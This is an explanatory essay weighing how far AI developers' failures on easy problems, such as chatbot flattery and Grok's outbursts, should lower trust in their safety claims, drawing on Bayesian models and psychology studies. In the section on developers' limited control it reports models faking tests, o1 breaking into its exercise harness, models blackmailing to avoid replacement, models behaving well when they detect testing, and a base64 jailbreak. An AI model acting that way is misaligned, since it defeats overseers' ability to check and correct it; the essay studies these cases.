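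A developer that calls its own model dangerous gains trust. If an unreliable developer would say so only 10% of the time, r rises to 0.95, and the listener should put the chance of danger at about 98%. Even after the easy failure, the admission would raise the listener's estimate of danger from 50% to 86%. An admission of danger from a distrusted developer is therefore slightly stronger evidence than a reassurance from a trusted one. These figures depend on the 10% assumption. A company that exaggerated danger to advertise its product's power, as LeCun suspects some do, would not earn the same trust.

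If the same developer retests the model and again reports that it is safe, the listener's belief that it is safe rises only from 84% to 86%, because the listener mainly doubts the developer and a second report does little to remove that doubt. If an independent tester with the same reliability also reports that the model is safe, belief rises to 97%.

Bovens and Hartmann found cases in which another positive report from the same source makes a hypothesis less credible. This happens when the source is probably unreliable and prone to positive reports, and the hypothesis makes each test only somewhat more likely to succeed. Suppose that r is 0.33 and a is 0.9, and that a safe model passes each of two tests 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a dangerous one. A report that the model passed one test raises belief in safety from 50% to 52.5%. A report that it also passed the other lowers that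 belief to about 51%. Even a safe model would rarely pass both tests, so the listener mostly learns that the developer tends to report a pass whatever the result.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The model divides developers into those who are always right and those whose claims carry no information. Real developers fall in between, and philosophers have criticised the simplification. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau objects to treating unreliable sources as random and instead models them as biased, so that each gives the same answer every time. That seems a better description of a company selling a product, but it hardly changes the example. If an unreliable developer always says "safe", a is 1, and the easy failure lowers belief from 83% to 60% instead of from 84% to 61%.

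*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) raises the more serious criticism that both accounts treat information from an unreliable source as totally irrelevant. A careless developer's tests would probably catch some dangerous models. Suppose the developer calls 95% of safe models safe, but also 60% of dangerous ones. Its claim is then some evidence of safety even when the listener is sure that it is careless. Belief in safety starts at 89% and falls to 71% after the easy failure. The drop is still large, but the claim remains stronger evidence than it would be if careless tests were uninformative.

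The result depends much more on whether reliability comes in two kinds or in degrees. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) uses a model in which each source is right at an unknown rate, and each observation with a known outcome updates the estimate of that rate. If a listener's opinion of a source is equivalent to ten past observations, eight right and two wrong, the expected rate is 80%, as in the example above. One more error makes the record eight out of eleven, or 73%, so trust falls by seven percentage points rather than forty-seven.

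Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different cases. Counting errors makes sense when each one is much like the others, as with a weather forecaster. The two-kinds model fits a failure that exposes something lasting about the source, such as a company's habit of launching without testing. Much of the disagreement about how seriously to take an easy failure may arise because critics treat it as a sign of what kind of company it is, while defenders add one error to a long record.

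Bovens and Hartmann also assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. They consider this plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the source are independent of the hypothesis. That is usually true of a thermometer. But a developer reports on a model it built, and a careless developer may be more likely both to build a dangerous model and to misjudge it. In that case, an easy failure should lower belief in safety even before the developer makes a safety claim. How far weakness on easy problems carries over to hard ones is an empirical question that can't be settled from the 5% and 40% figures.

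### One in a million

A chatbot that goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million will do so about 1,000 times in a billion conversations, enough to fill a website with alarming screenshots. A chatbot that fails a hundred times as often will produce the same number in only ten million conversations. Someone who sees the 1,000 screenshots but doesn't know how many conversations they were drawn from can't tell which chatbot produced them.

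The missing denominator can make a failure almost useless as evidence about the developer. In the worked example, 5% and 40% are the chances that each kind of developer would produce the evidence the listener has seen. If the listener has learned only that the chatbot failed at least once in a billion conversations, both chances are close to 100%, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and r should barely change.

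How the listener came across the failure therefore matters a lot. Imagine that reliable developers' chatbots fail in one conversation in a million and unreliable developers' chatbots in one in 10,000. If someone picks a single conversation at random and it is a failure, r should fall from 0.8 to about 0.04. If someone searches until they find a failure, r should barely move, because the search would have succeeded with either kind of developer. People who compile failures to discredit a company are searching in this way, and users who share only the one strange answer they received that month are doing the same thing less deliberately.

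Some of the easy failures of the last two years don't have this problem. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was part of its normal behaviour, not a rare failure that someone went looking for. Greenblatt described failures from his own work, where he also saw the jobs that went well. Tang and colleagues reported the share of conversations in which each model gave way.

A failure rate of one in a million may still be unacceptable if each failure does great harm. That is a reason to worry about the product, but it doesn't show that the developer's statements are less likely to be true.

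### Many failures with one cause

The worked example can be applied three times to three easy failures only if the failures are independent given the developer's reliability. In that case, the odds that the developer is reliable would fall from 4:1 to 1:128, and r would drop below 0.01. But if one faulty update caused all three failures, the second and third were almost certain to follow the first whether or not the developer was reliable. They add almost nothing to the evidence, and r should stay at 0.33.

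The same applies to reports. The model in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating* traces each report to the original observation and counts that observation once, however many reports repeat it. For the source that had been right eight times out of ten, three separate errors would lower the expected accuracy to 62%, while three reports of one error would lower it only to 73%. The many complaints and news stories about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 likewise all described one update.

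Grok's failures in 2025 are harder to count. The July posts were a single episode, but they followed two others with different immediate causes, and xAI had promised tighter controls after the second. A new failure after a promised repair should lower trust somewhat further, because a reliable developer would have been less likely to let the problem return.

### Incompetent or dishonest?

A single reliability score combines competence and honesty, but a failure may be evidence about only one of them. Competence also varies by subject. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of a carpenter who knows about wood but can't advise on neurosurgery.

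Splitting r into competence and honesty shows how much this matters. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that a developer is competent to judge whether its model is safe and, independently, a 90% chance that it is honest. Its judgement is reliable only if it is both, so r is 0.81 and its claim of safety raises the listener's belief that the model is safe to 85%. Now suppose the developer's chatbot has an easy failure that is eight times more probable if the developer is incompetent but has no bearing on its honesty. The chance of competence falls to 53%, r falls to 0.48, and the same claim raises belief in safety only to 67%.

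Other statements by the same developer depend only on its honesty, such as whether it ran a particular test before launch, which a company can know without special skill. The listener's belief in that statement would be 92% both before and after the easy failure (again starting from 50%, with a at 0.9). Catching the developer in a lie would affect both kinds of statement. If the chance of honesty fell to 53%, belief in the statement about the test would fall to 69%, and belief in the developer's judgement of safety would fall to 67%.

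A flattering chatbot is evidence about how its developer trains and tests chatbots. It is weaker evidence about how well another team at the company tests whether its models would help someone make biological weapons, and it isn't direct evidence that the company lies. People may infer that the company is dishonest without noticing they have done so, because the chatbot's own behaviour looks dishonest.

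### Whether people judge sources this way

Psychologists have compared people's judgements with this kind of arithmetic. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another, for example, that a drug is safe because no experiment has found side effects. Some versions mentioned one experiment and others fifty. The speaker had read about this evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an unknown sender. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10.

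Better sources and more experiments both raised the ratings, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Bayes' rule gives this result because it combines factors by multiplying them. Fifty experiments should persuade a listener much more than one does, but only if the listener believes they took place.

In a second experiment, Hahn and colleagues asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an energy drink would increase their energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from an independent consumer watchdog or a junk email, and its arguments were strong, weaker or very weak. The source made a statistically significant difference only for the weaker arguments, not for the strong or very weak ones. After the strong message from the watchdog, average belief was 7.6 out of 10, which might be the ceiling that the theory sets for a partly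 reliable source. The rating might also reflect people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, although Hahn and colleagues had seen more extreme ratings in similar studies.

These experiments test the direction of people's judgements but not their exact size. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested size as well in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, with three experiments on the argument that an idea must be bad because Hitler favoured it. In two of them they asked participants for the relevant probabilities, and in the third they supplied frequencies themselves. They used these figures to calculate how convincing the argument should seem, and participants' ratings closely matched the calculations each time. So people can use frequencies well when they are given them, but a collection of screenshots doesn't provide any.

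Some theories of argument treat a personal attack as a breach of the rules of discussion and predict that it shouldn't change anyone's belief in the conclusion. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) tested this in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* by measuring how much such attacks changed belief. They found people extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant as evidence, which these theories couldn't explain. They think jurors are very unlikely to be able to suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character. This extrapolates from their experiment to the courtroom, but it suggests that people do apply something like Walton's question about whether character is relevant.

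Older experiments also provide evidence that people revise their beliefs too little. In the standard experiment, a researcher draws coloured chips from a bag, and participants estimate which of several mixtures the bag contains. Their estimates usually move less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may reasonably doubt the researcher, since the supposedly random draws are typically arranged in advance. If so, people who seem to revise too little may only be discounting an unreliable source.

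### Judging the speaker by the claim

People also judge a source's reliability by what the source says. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate someone's reliability from a brief description, then again after reading one claim by that person. For example, Michael was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Nobody told the participants whether any claim was true.

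An expected claim raised the speaker's rating by about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a surprising one lowered it by 1.12. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited online, expected claims again raised the rating, but surprising ones lowered it by only 0.2 points, and the data were compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

In a larger experiment, 416 people heard Michael make an expected or a surprising claim, then a neutral one about a new heart medicine, and rated only the neutral claim. They rated it 0.64 points less convincing after a surprising claim than after an expected one. They seem to have revised their view of Michael's reliability without being asked to consider it. The effect is modest, but it appeared after a single surprising claim.

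Collins and colleagues also found that people treat an unreliable source's claim as evidence for the opposite, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's model such a source is merely uninformative. Ninety-nine people rated a claim on its own and again after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.84 points, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. In the repeat with 79 people, unreliable sources lowered it by 1.73.

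Treating a speaker's claim as evidence against itself makes sense if the speaker is wrong more often than chance, as a consistent liar is, but most unreliable speakers aren't. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), a preliminary report, includes a five-year-old with a toy weather station among its sources. A child's guess at the temperature in Stockholm is no reason to think the temperature was something else. Some of the drop in ratings may come from the question, which asked how convincing the claim was, not how likely it was to be true. But anyone who reasons this way about AI will conclude that a model is dangerous because a developer they distrust said it was safe, and a merely unreliable developer's word can't show that.

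Agreement from other people can restore trust in a speaker. Madsen and colleagues had 100 people read that the historical chance of the UK stock market crashing within six months was 5%. Participants still put the chance at 32% on average. When they were then told that an economist was completely certain of a crash, they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. Their trust in the economist recovered when two more economists said the same.

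Then the participants learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same theories. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, especially if the school had a poor reputation. Madsen and colleagues repeated the study with another 100 people without revealing the school's reputation. A shared school still lowered both ratings, while different schools did not. People can therefore allow for a common cause when somebody points it out, but readers of a hundred reports about one chatbot's outburst rarely have anyone to do that.

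### How this can entrench disagreement

Judging a speaker by how plausible their claim sounds is reasonable when there is no other evidence. But people who start with different opinions will then come to trust different speakers.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. A researcher neither of them knows warns that it is very dangerous. Both start with r, the probability that the researcher is reliable, at 0.6, and assume that an unreliable researcher would give the warning half the time. Ann's belief in the danger rises to 94% and Ben's rises to 50%, so they now disagree less about the danger but more about whether to trust the researcher. Ann thought a reliable researcher would probably give this warning, so her r rises to 0.71. Ben found the warning surprising, so his r falls to 0.38.

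The researcher then makes a separate claim, that a certain company has hidden some test results. Ann and Ben had both thought this was 50% likely. Ann now thinks it is 85% likely, and Ben 69%. They now disagree, although both heard the same words and neither made a mistake. If they each then choose the sources they trust most, Ann will hear more warnings and Ben more reassurance, and the gap will widen.

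The gap would widen faster if Ben treated a distrusted speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite, as many of Collins and colleagues' participants seemed to. Each new warning would then make him more confident that AI is safe. Collins and colleagues report that in computer simulations, groups whose members reason this way typically split into opposed camps. They also point out that surprising claims are far more common than claims known to be false, so people have many more occasions to lose trust in a speaker for saying something surprising than for being wrong.

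Ben can also make the mistake of counting the same doubt twice. He found the warning implausible and trusted the researcher less for making it. If he then cites the researcher's unreliability as another reason to reject that warning, he is treating his original opinion as new evidence. His 50% already accounts for the loss of trust.

Easy failures are a better basis for judging a speaker because people can recognise them whatever they think about the danger. Ann and Ben can both see that a script printed errors and that the model reported success. They may still disagree about how strongly the failure counts against the developer. If Ben thinks 30% of reliable developers would have had the same failure and Ann thinks only 5% would, then with the figures in the worked example, Ben's belief in the developer's safety claim would be 81% and Ann's would be 61%. Data on how often other developers'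 models fail in the same way could settle that disagreement.

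## Does failing at easy problems predict failing at hard ones?

Many critics of AI developers argue from today's failures to tomorrow's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot reliably stop unwanted behaviour in today's AI systems.
2. Much more capable systems will be harder to control.
3. So developers' assurances that they will control those systems deserve little trust.

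The argument that developers who fail at an easy AI problem will also fail at a hard one depends on the premise that they fail at the easy problem because they lack something the hard one also requires. A weightlifter who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 100 either, because lifting 100 takes everything that lifting 50 takes and more. But a lifter who leaves the 50-kilogram bar on the floor may not have tried, or may be saving his strength for the heavier one. And we can't learn much about whether he can swim from how he does with either bar.

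How much an easy failure should reduce trust depends on how strongly it predicts failure at hard problems. Suppose a listener gives a developer a 30% chance of eventually controlling much more capable systems. If a developer able to do that could never have the easy failure, seeing one lowers the chance to zero. If such a developer would have it 40% of the time, and a developer that will not succeed would have it 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. If the failure is equally common among both, the chance stays at 30%. These figures are invented to show the range. Critics often talk as if the first case held, and most replies to them argue for something closer to the last.

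The conclusion also applies only to developers who give assurances. Failure at an easy problem makes Leike and Sutskever's warning about superintelligent AI (AI much smarter than people) more credible.

### How the argument developed

Scott Alexander made an early version of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried hard to stop the chatbot from saying offensive things or giving dangerous instructions, by rewarding good answers in training and penalising bad ones. Users got round this with tricks that no human employee would have fallen for. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to hot-wire a car if the request was in base 64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Alexander argued that this was worrying even for readers who didn't care about hot-wiring or rude chatbots, because OpenAI had put some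 of the smartest people in the world on the problem and still couldn't solve it. He would have worried less if OpenAI had a better method in reserve for more powerful systems, but the people he asked admitted that they had none.

He gave two reasons why the problem would get harder. Developers were correcting failures after users found them, which stops working once a single failure would be disastrous. A more intelligent system might also work out that it was being trained, behave well while anyone was watching, and misbehave later.

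Yudkowsky and Soares reached a similar conclusion in 2025, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on their book's website. They don't think any team using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They add that even if it were possible, an AI company would almost certainly fumble it, "given the level of competence and seriousness we see today". Failures on easy problems support only the second claim. If no team could succeed, even the best developer would fail, and a record on easy problems wouldn't help anyone decide which developer to trust.

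Some people hope that the most reckless companies will be too incompetent to build anything dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down known flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect carelessness about safety to carry over to harder safety problems, but not to harder engineering problems in general. This is reasonable, because customers notice a weak product sooner than a weak safety process. They also concede that a company can be bad at one thing and very good at another, and several replies on the developers' behalf depend on that.

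MIRI's 2026 memo on developers' limited control describes present failures as "clear early indicators" that the technology is very difficult to control, and supports the argument with five points. Developers grow modern AI systems through automated processes, so engineers who find a fault can usually only patch it by trial and error. A friendly manner doesn't show that a system is friendly underneath. AI systems sometimes do harmful things to achieve a goal. More capable systems deceive and cheat more often without prompting. This deception is starting to undermine the tests that developers rely on.

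The examples vary in how well they support those points. xAI eventually had to order Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects, so that it would stop echoing its owner, and that does look like patching. When the target in a hacking exercise failed to start, OpenAI's o1 model broke into the program running the exercise and used it to get the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard programming problems, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot. The memo also cites an estimate by Sharma and co-workers that about 76,000 AI conversations a day could severely distort someone's grasp of reality. That number is alarming, but readers can't turn it into a failure rate because the memo doesn't give the total number of conversations.

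Some of the worst behaviour on the list comes from artificial situations. In experiments by Lynch and co-workers, models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets, but only when the scenario left no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. The evidence about testing is more useful to the argument. Alexander had only predicted that a clever system would behave better when watched, but by 2025 Schoen and co-workers had found models that recognised they were being tested and behaved well to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. This directly supports the second premise, because a developer can't correct a fault that the system hides.

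Several of MIRI's examples come from developers' own system cards. Those developers found and disclosed the faults but lacked a way to prevent them. This is a weak reason to doubt their reports, though a better one to doubt a promise that the next model will be free of such faults.

### Did developers fail, or choose not to succeed?

Jasmine Sun, of the newsletter jasmi.news, objected to treating ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 as a failure of control. She argued that OpenAI is a product company as well as a research laboratory, and product companies test changes on users and release whatever improves their metrics. Because people like flattery, she thought a flattering chatbot was inevitable. She also wrote that OpenAI could make it less obsequious and "eventually did." She thought the conflict was between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want from AI and what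 they reward with a thumbs-up. She read Grok's fixation on "white genocide" in May 2025 in a similar way, as behavior that suited Musk but not users who had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

If Sun is right, the first premise is false for some of the best-known cases. Her explanation fits the April update well, since OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after launch, but it fits the other failures less well. Withdrawing the update removed only the extra flattery, and Tang and colleagues found that newer models still give in to users who argue with them, though a commercial motive might explain part of that too. It is harder to see what a company gains when its model tells a paying programmer that unfinished work is finished. Musk also had good reason to stop Grok praising Hitler when he complained that he couldn't do so through the system prompt.

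When a developer assures people that it will control a dangerous system, it is claiming both that it can and that it will. If a company could have prevented a harm but didn't because users liked the product, people have less reason to doubt the first claim and more reason to doubt the second. Sun accepts this, and thinks companies might learn to steer their systems reliably and still create tremendous risk, because of pressure from the market, a government or a chief executive to do something the public doesn't want.

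Companies may treat catastrophic risks differently from small harms, because flattery brings users back, whereas a catastrophe could destroy the company. A business that is careless about small harms therefore isn't necessarily as careless about large ones. But Boeing's strong interest in its aircraft not crashing didn't prevent crashes. The pressure to release a product is usually immediate, while a disaster is only a possibility, and managers may persuade themselves that it won't happen.

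### Repairing faults after release

Software companies routinely release a product, learn how it fails, and fix it. Anyone who judges them by their first release will underestimate their competence. An AI developer might therefore say that it tolerates easy failures in weak systems because it can fix them, and that such failures are a normal part of a method that works.

Alexander largely agreed about weak systems. He reported that Redwood Research had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate of a story-writing AI being trained to avoid violence. OpenAI would have far more examples, and he expected it to reach something like ordinary computer security, where only spies and a few obsessives can break the product. If every further 6,000 examples halved the failure rate again, 60,000 would reduce it to about a thousandth of the original. A developer can tolerate the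 remaining failures if each only produces an embarrassing screenshot, but not if a single one could cause a disaster.

The defence therefore works for today's easy failures but doesn't support the developer's assurance about stronger systems. Skill at repairing faults after release is of little use when the first serious fault can't be repaired. A developer could fix every easy failure this way and still not have shown that it can get a dangerous system right before release.

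How a developer fixes easy failures is still informative. Alexander hoped that the first few serious failures would be small, and thought that a lot would then depend on whether companies changed their approach or merely patched it. A developer that responds to a flattery scandal by testing every later model for flattery has learned something that should help with harder problems.

### Is alignment only as hard as the steam engine?

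The dispute over how much time developers will have for repairs is part of a wider one about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Anthropic's Chris Olah drew a graph of how hard people think it will be to align superintelligent AI, and the steam engine marks one of the easier possibilities. Engineers developed steam engines over many decades and learned from the ones that broke. If alignment is similar, developers could keep improving their current training and testing methods all the way to superintelligence, without ever needing everything to work the first time.

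One critic of this view pointed out that even steam power caused an unexpected problem. Thomas Savery patented a commercial steam pump in 1698, and others improved on it for decades. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, because no earlier steam device had needed them, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. The critic asked readers to imagine having to design that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and dying if they got it wrong. If a superintelligent system causes a similarly new problem, developers may lose control of the system before they can fix it.

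Other people replied that AI development is more gradual than the jump from a pump to a vehicle. Developers will probably train many smaller versions of an architecture before the largest one, and can check whether their methods still work at each size. A new kind of problem is possible at every step, but not necessarily likely. If each of ten steps had a 5% chance of an unforeseen problem that nobody could undo, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. At 1% per step, it would be about 10%. The two sides mostly disagree about how large the probability is, and nobody has measured it.

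The critic also objected that developers can fail at an easy problem if they don't take it seriously, and thought that no leading company had credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came. Even assuming that alignment is easy and that methods developed on weak systems carry over to stronger ones, the critic put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%, an off-the-cuff estimate.

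Easy failures should matter most to people who trust developers because they think alignment is manageable. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, careful and careless developers will both fail, so evidence of carelessness changes little. If it is only as hard as building the steam engine, success depends on noticing small faults, finding their causes and fixing them before building the next machine. OpenAI neglected that work when it launched the April update despite its testers' unease.

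### Different skills and different priorities

A developer might be bad at preventing easy failures but good at the hard problem, because the two require different skills and perhaps different teams. Similarly, good mathematicians can be poor at mental arithmetic.

Whether this is persuasive depends on the developer's plan. If it plans to train stronger systems largely as it trains present ones, that method's failures on weak systems are relevant. If it plans to invent a new method, neither its current failures nor its current successes are much evidence of whether that method will work, so a listener has to rely on the developer's arguments instead.

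Many plans also involve using AI systems to do much of the alignment research. The overselling Greenblatt described, which can waste a programmer's time, would then make the hard problem harder too. People already struggle to tell good alignment results from bad ones, so a model that oversells its work could convince a safety team that an unsolved problem was solved.

Developers might also neglect easy failures because they are busy with severe ones. A hospital that treats heart attacks before sprained wrists will have some unhappy patients, but their complaints aren't evidence that it can't treat heart attacks. Similarly, a developer with a flattering chatbot could still be competent and have good priorities, which makes this explanation a better defence of the developer than Sun's. It can't explain the April update by itself, though, because OpenAI released a change that made the flattery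 worse, rather than just leaving an old fault unfixed while it worked on something more urgent.

The explanation also needs evidence that the developer works hardest on the worst dangers. An outsider can visit the hospital's heart ward or look up its death rate. If the only evidence about the developer is its own statements, listeners have to take its word in order to excuse a reason for distrusting it. Visible spending, published methods and results from independent testers would make the claim much stronger.

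### Witnesses who miss the details

Lawyers use a version of the easy-to-hard argument in court when they say that a witness who can't remember what was on the walls can't be trusted to recognise the thief. In 1981 the psychologists Gary Wells and Michael Leippe examined this assumption by staging a theft, asking witnesses to identify the thief from photographs, and testing their memory for incidental details. Witnesses who identified the thief correctly tended to remember fewer details than those who picked someone innocent. Wells and Leippe warned that jurors can be misled if they judge an identification by the witness's memory for such details.

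A later experiment, which varied 14 features of a filmed robbery and of the line-up that followed, found the same negative relationship. Witnesses who remembered more incidental details were more willing to pick somebody from the line-up, but less likely to be right. A likely explanation for both results is that attention is limited, so witnesses who look at the thief's face notice less of their surroundings.

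These experiments show that failure at an apparently easier task can be a poor predictor of failure at a harder one, and can even go with success at it. This makes it more plausible that a developer could neglect flattery because it is concentrating on something worse. But a witness has limited attention and perhaps half a minute, while a developer can hire more people. Flattery and more dangerous faults may also come from the same training, whereas the pictures on a wall are unrelated to a thief's face. The experiments therefore refute the general rule that people who fail at small things fail at large ones, but they don't show that it fails for AI developers.

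### Minor injuries and deaths at work

Industrial safety is a closer comparison because it concerns organisations. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many safety managers believe that small and large accidents have similar causes, so preventing the small ones will prevent the large ones. Heinrich's data are no longer available, so nobody can verify his ratio, and studies have given mixed results on whether the causes are similar.

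*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) looked for the pattern in more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines must report accidents to a federal agency, including certain dangerous events that injure nobody. Yorio and Moore sorted the incidents by severity, from these events up to permanent disabilities and deaths, and compared each mine's incidents in one year with its deaths in the next. Mines with more of the less serious incidents were more likely to have a death the following year. More severe incidents predicted a death more strongly, although this depended on how the researchers grouped injuries by severity.

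National figures seem to show the opposite. According to ISHN's *Preventing death on the job*, a trade magazine article, every major measure of non-fatal injury and illness at American workplaces declined from 2003, but the rate of fatal injuries was the same in 2006 as in 2003. Three years is a short period, and employers may have reported a smaller share of their minor injuries. Even so, both findings could be correct. A badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind, which would make its minor injuries a useful warning. But an employer could prevent many minor injuries, for example by handing out better gloves, without removing the hazards that kill people.

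An easy failure could be a real warning about an AI developer even though fixing it would not make the developer's stronger systems any safer. A company that stopped its chatbot from flattering people would have removed the symptom, but whether it had also dealt with the cause would depend on the fix. Better tests and a rule that testers can block a launch might prevent other failures too, but a line in the system prompt asking for less praise would not.

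The mining figures can't supply a likelihood ratio for AI developers. Yorio and Moore had tens of thousands of mines and a clear outcome, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and none has yet tried to control a superintelligent system. Counts of minor incidents also depend on who reports them. In a related study, Yorio and his co-workers found that reported near misses increased after deaths. Work may have become more dangerous, but people may also have started reporting things they used to ignore. Similarly, a developer that publishes many of its own failures could be unusually careless, or it could just be more open about them than other developers.

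The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, is a warning against relying on the easy measure. An independent panel funded by BP later examined safety at all five of the company's American refineries. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns the leaks and equipment failures that can blow up a plant. BP had worked on personal safety and greatly improved its injury rates, but it mistook the improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

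The panel's job was not to determine the cause of the explosion, so its report doesn't show that BP's faith in injury rates led to the deaths. The Chemical Safety Board did investigate the accident. Its chair, Carolyn Merritt, similarly says in EHS Today's *CSB* that BP was fixed on injury rates as a measure of risk and failed to recognise the warning signs, although executives in London had received audits and studies of the problems.

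BP did well on the easy problem and badly on the hard one, which is a reason not to be reassured by a polite, accurate chatbot. A developer that cited falling rates of flattery as proof that it could control dangerous systems would be repeating BP's mistake. But BP's record doesn't show that failing at the easy problem is harmless, because a company can be bad at both.

The panel also found better warning signs than injury rates. Every refinery had cases of poor operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious risks. Those habits could contribute to many kinds of accidents. OpenAI's flattering chatbot resembles a minor injury, but OpenAI's decision to launch it without a relevant test is closer to the habits that worried the panel. A listener judging how a developer will handle a harder problem can learn more from how the failure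 got through than from what the chatbot said.

### How people generalise from an AI's mistakes

People who see an AI system fail at a simple task often conclude that it can't do difficult ones. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), one participant doubted that a robot could follow a moving object because it had failed the "much easier task" of getting around a stationary one. That inference may well have been sound, since both tasks involve steering around a room. Such an inference is less reliable when the tasks are related only in that people find one easier than the other.

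In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 problems from school mathematics tests to study how people predict ChatGPT's performance. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. The study had 911 people predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find hard, although the expectation was about half as strong for ChatGPT. People who saw ChatGPT fail also lowered their expectations more if most people could solve the problem. That would be sensible when judging a human pupil, but it was a mistake with ChatGPT, because its failures on easy problems did not predict worse performance than its failures on hard ones did.

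The same habit can make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between a person and an AI to solve two sets of problems. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of those whose AI had a name and a human manner still wanted to use it for both sets, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box". Some people had apparently concluded from its successes on hard problems that it must be good at easy ones.

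They found a similar effect outside the laboratory, with a parenting-advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real answers from it that missed the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have, and others were bizarre. The bizarre ones reduced people's confidence in the chatbot's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the bizarre answers chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more human mistakes. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use it, so the difference in actual use is less certain.

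Other research suggests that overconfidence can be the bigger problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed how well they expected it to answer another. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's expectations didn't change. When they did, people tended to become overconfident about the largest models. As a result, where mistakes were serious, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer unexpected gaps.

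A later experiment did not find that mistakes on easy tasks reduced reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, either all among the simplest diagrams or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents among people who had seen errors on simple diagrams and 25 among those who had seen errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

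Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Easy errors didn't clearly change the bids, but they did reduce people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange mistakes if the pattern is easy to learn, as it was here.

All these studies concern what people infer about an AI system, not about the company that built it. They give good reason to doubt that a system which miscounts letters must be too weak to be dangerous, since a model can fail at tasks a child can do and still outperform adults at others. They are a weaker reason to excuse developers. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants went wrong by judging a machine by what humans find easy or hard, but a developer is an organisation of people, and that standard suits much of its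 work, including deciding what to test before a launch.

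## How well have developers' safety claims and promises held up?

Whether developers kept their past promises and made accurate factual statements is more direct evidence of their reliability than how their chatbots behave. Promises and factual statements need to be judged separately because they fail for different reasons. A company may break a promise because it never meant to keep it, because it couldn't, or because keeping it became more expensive than expected. A company that made a false statement was either mistaken or lying at the time. A fair account also includes the promises that were kept and the statements that were true, which get less press coverage.

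### Sixteen companies and the White House

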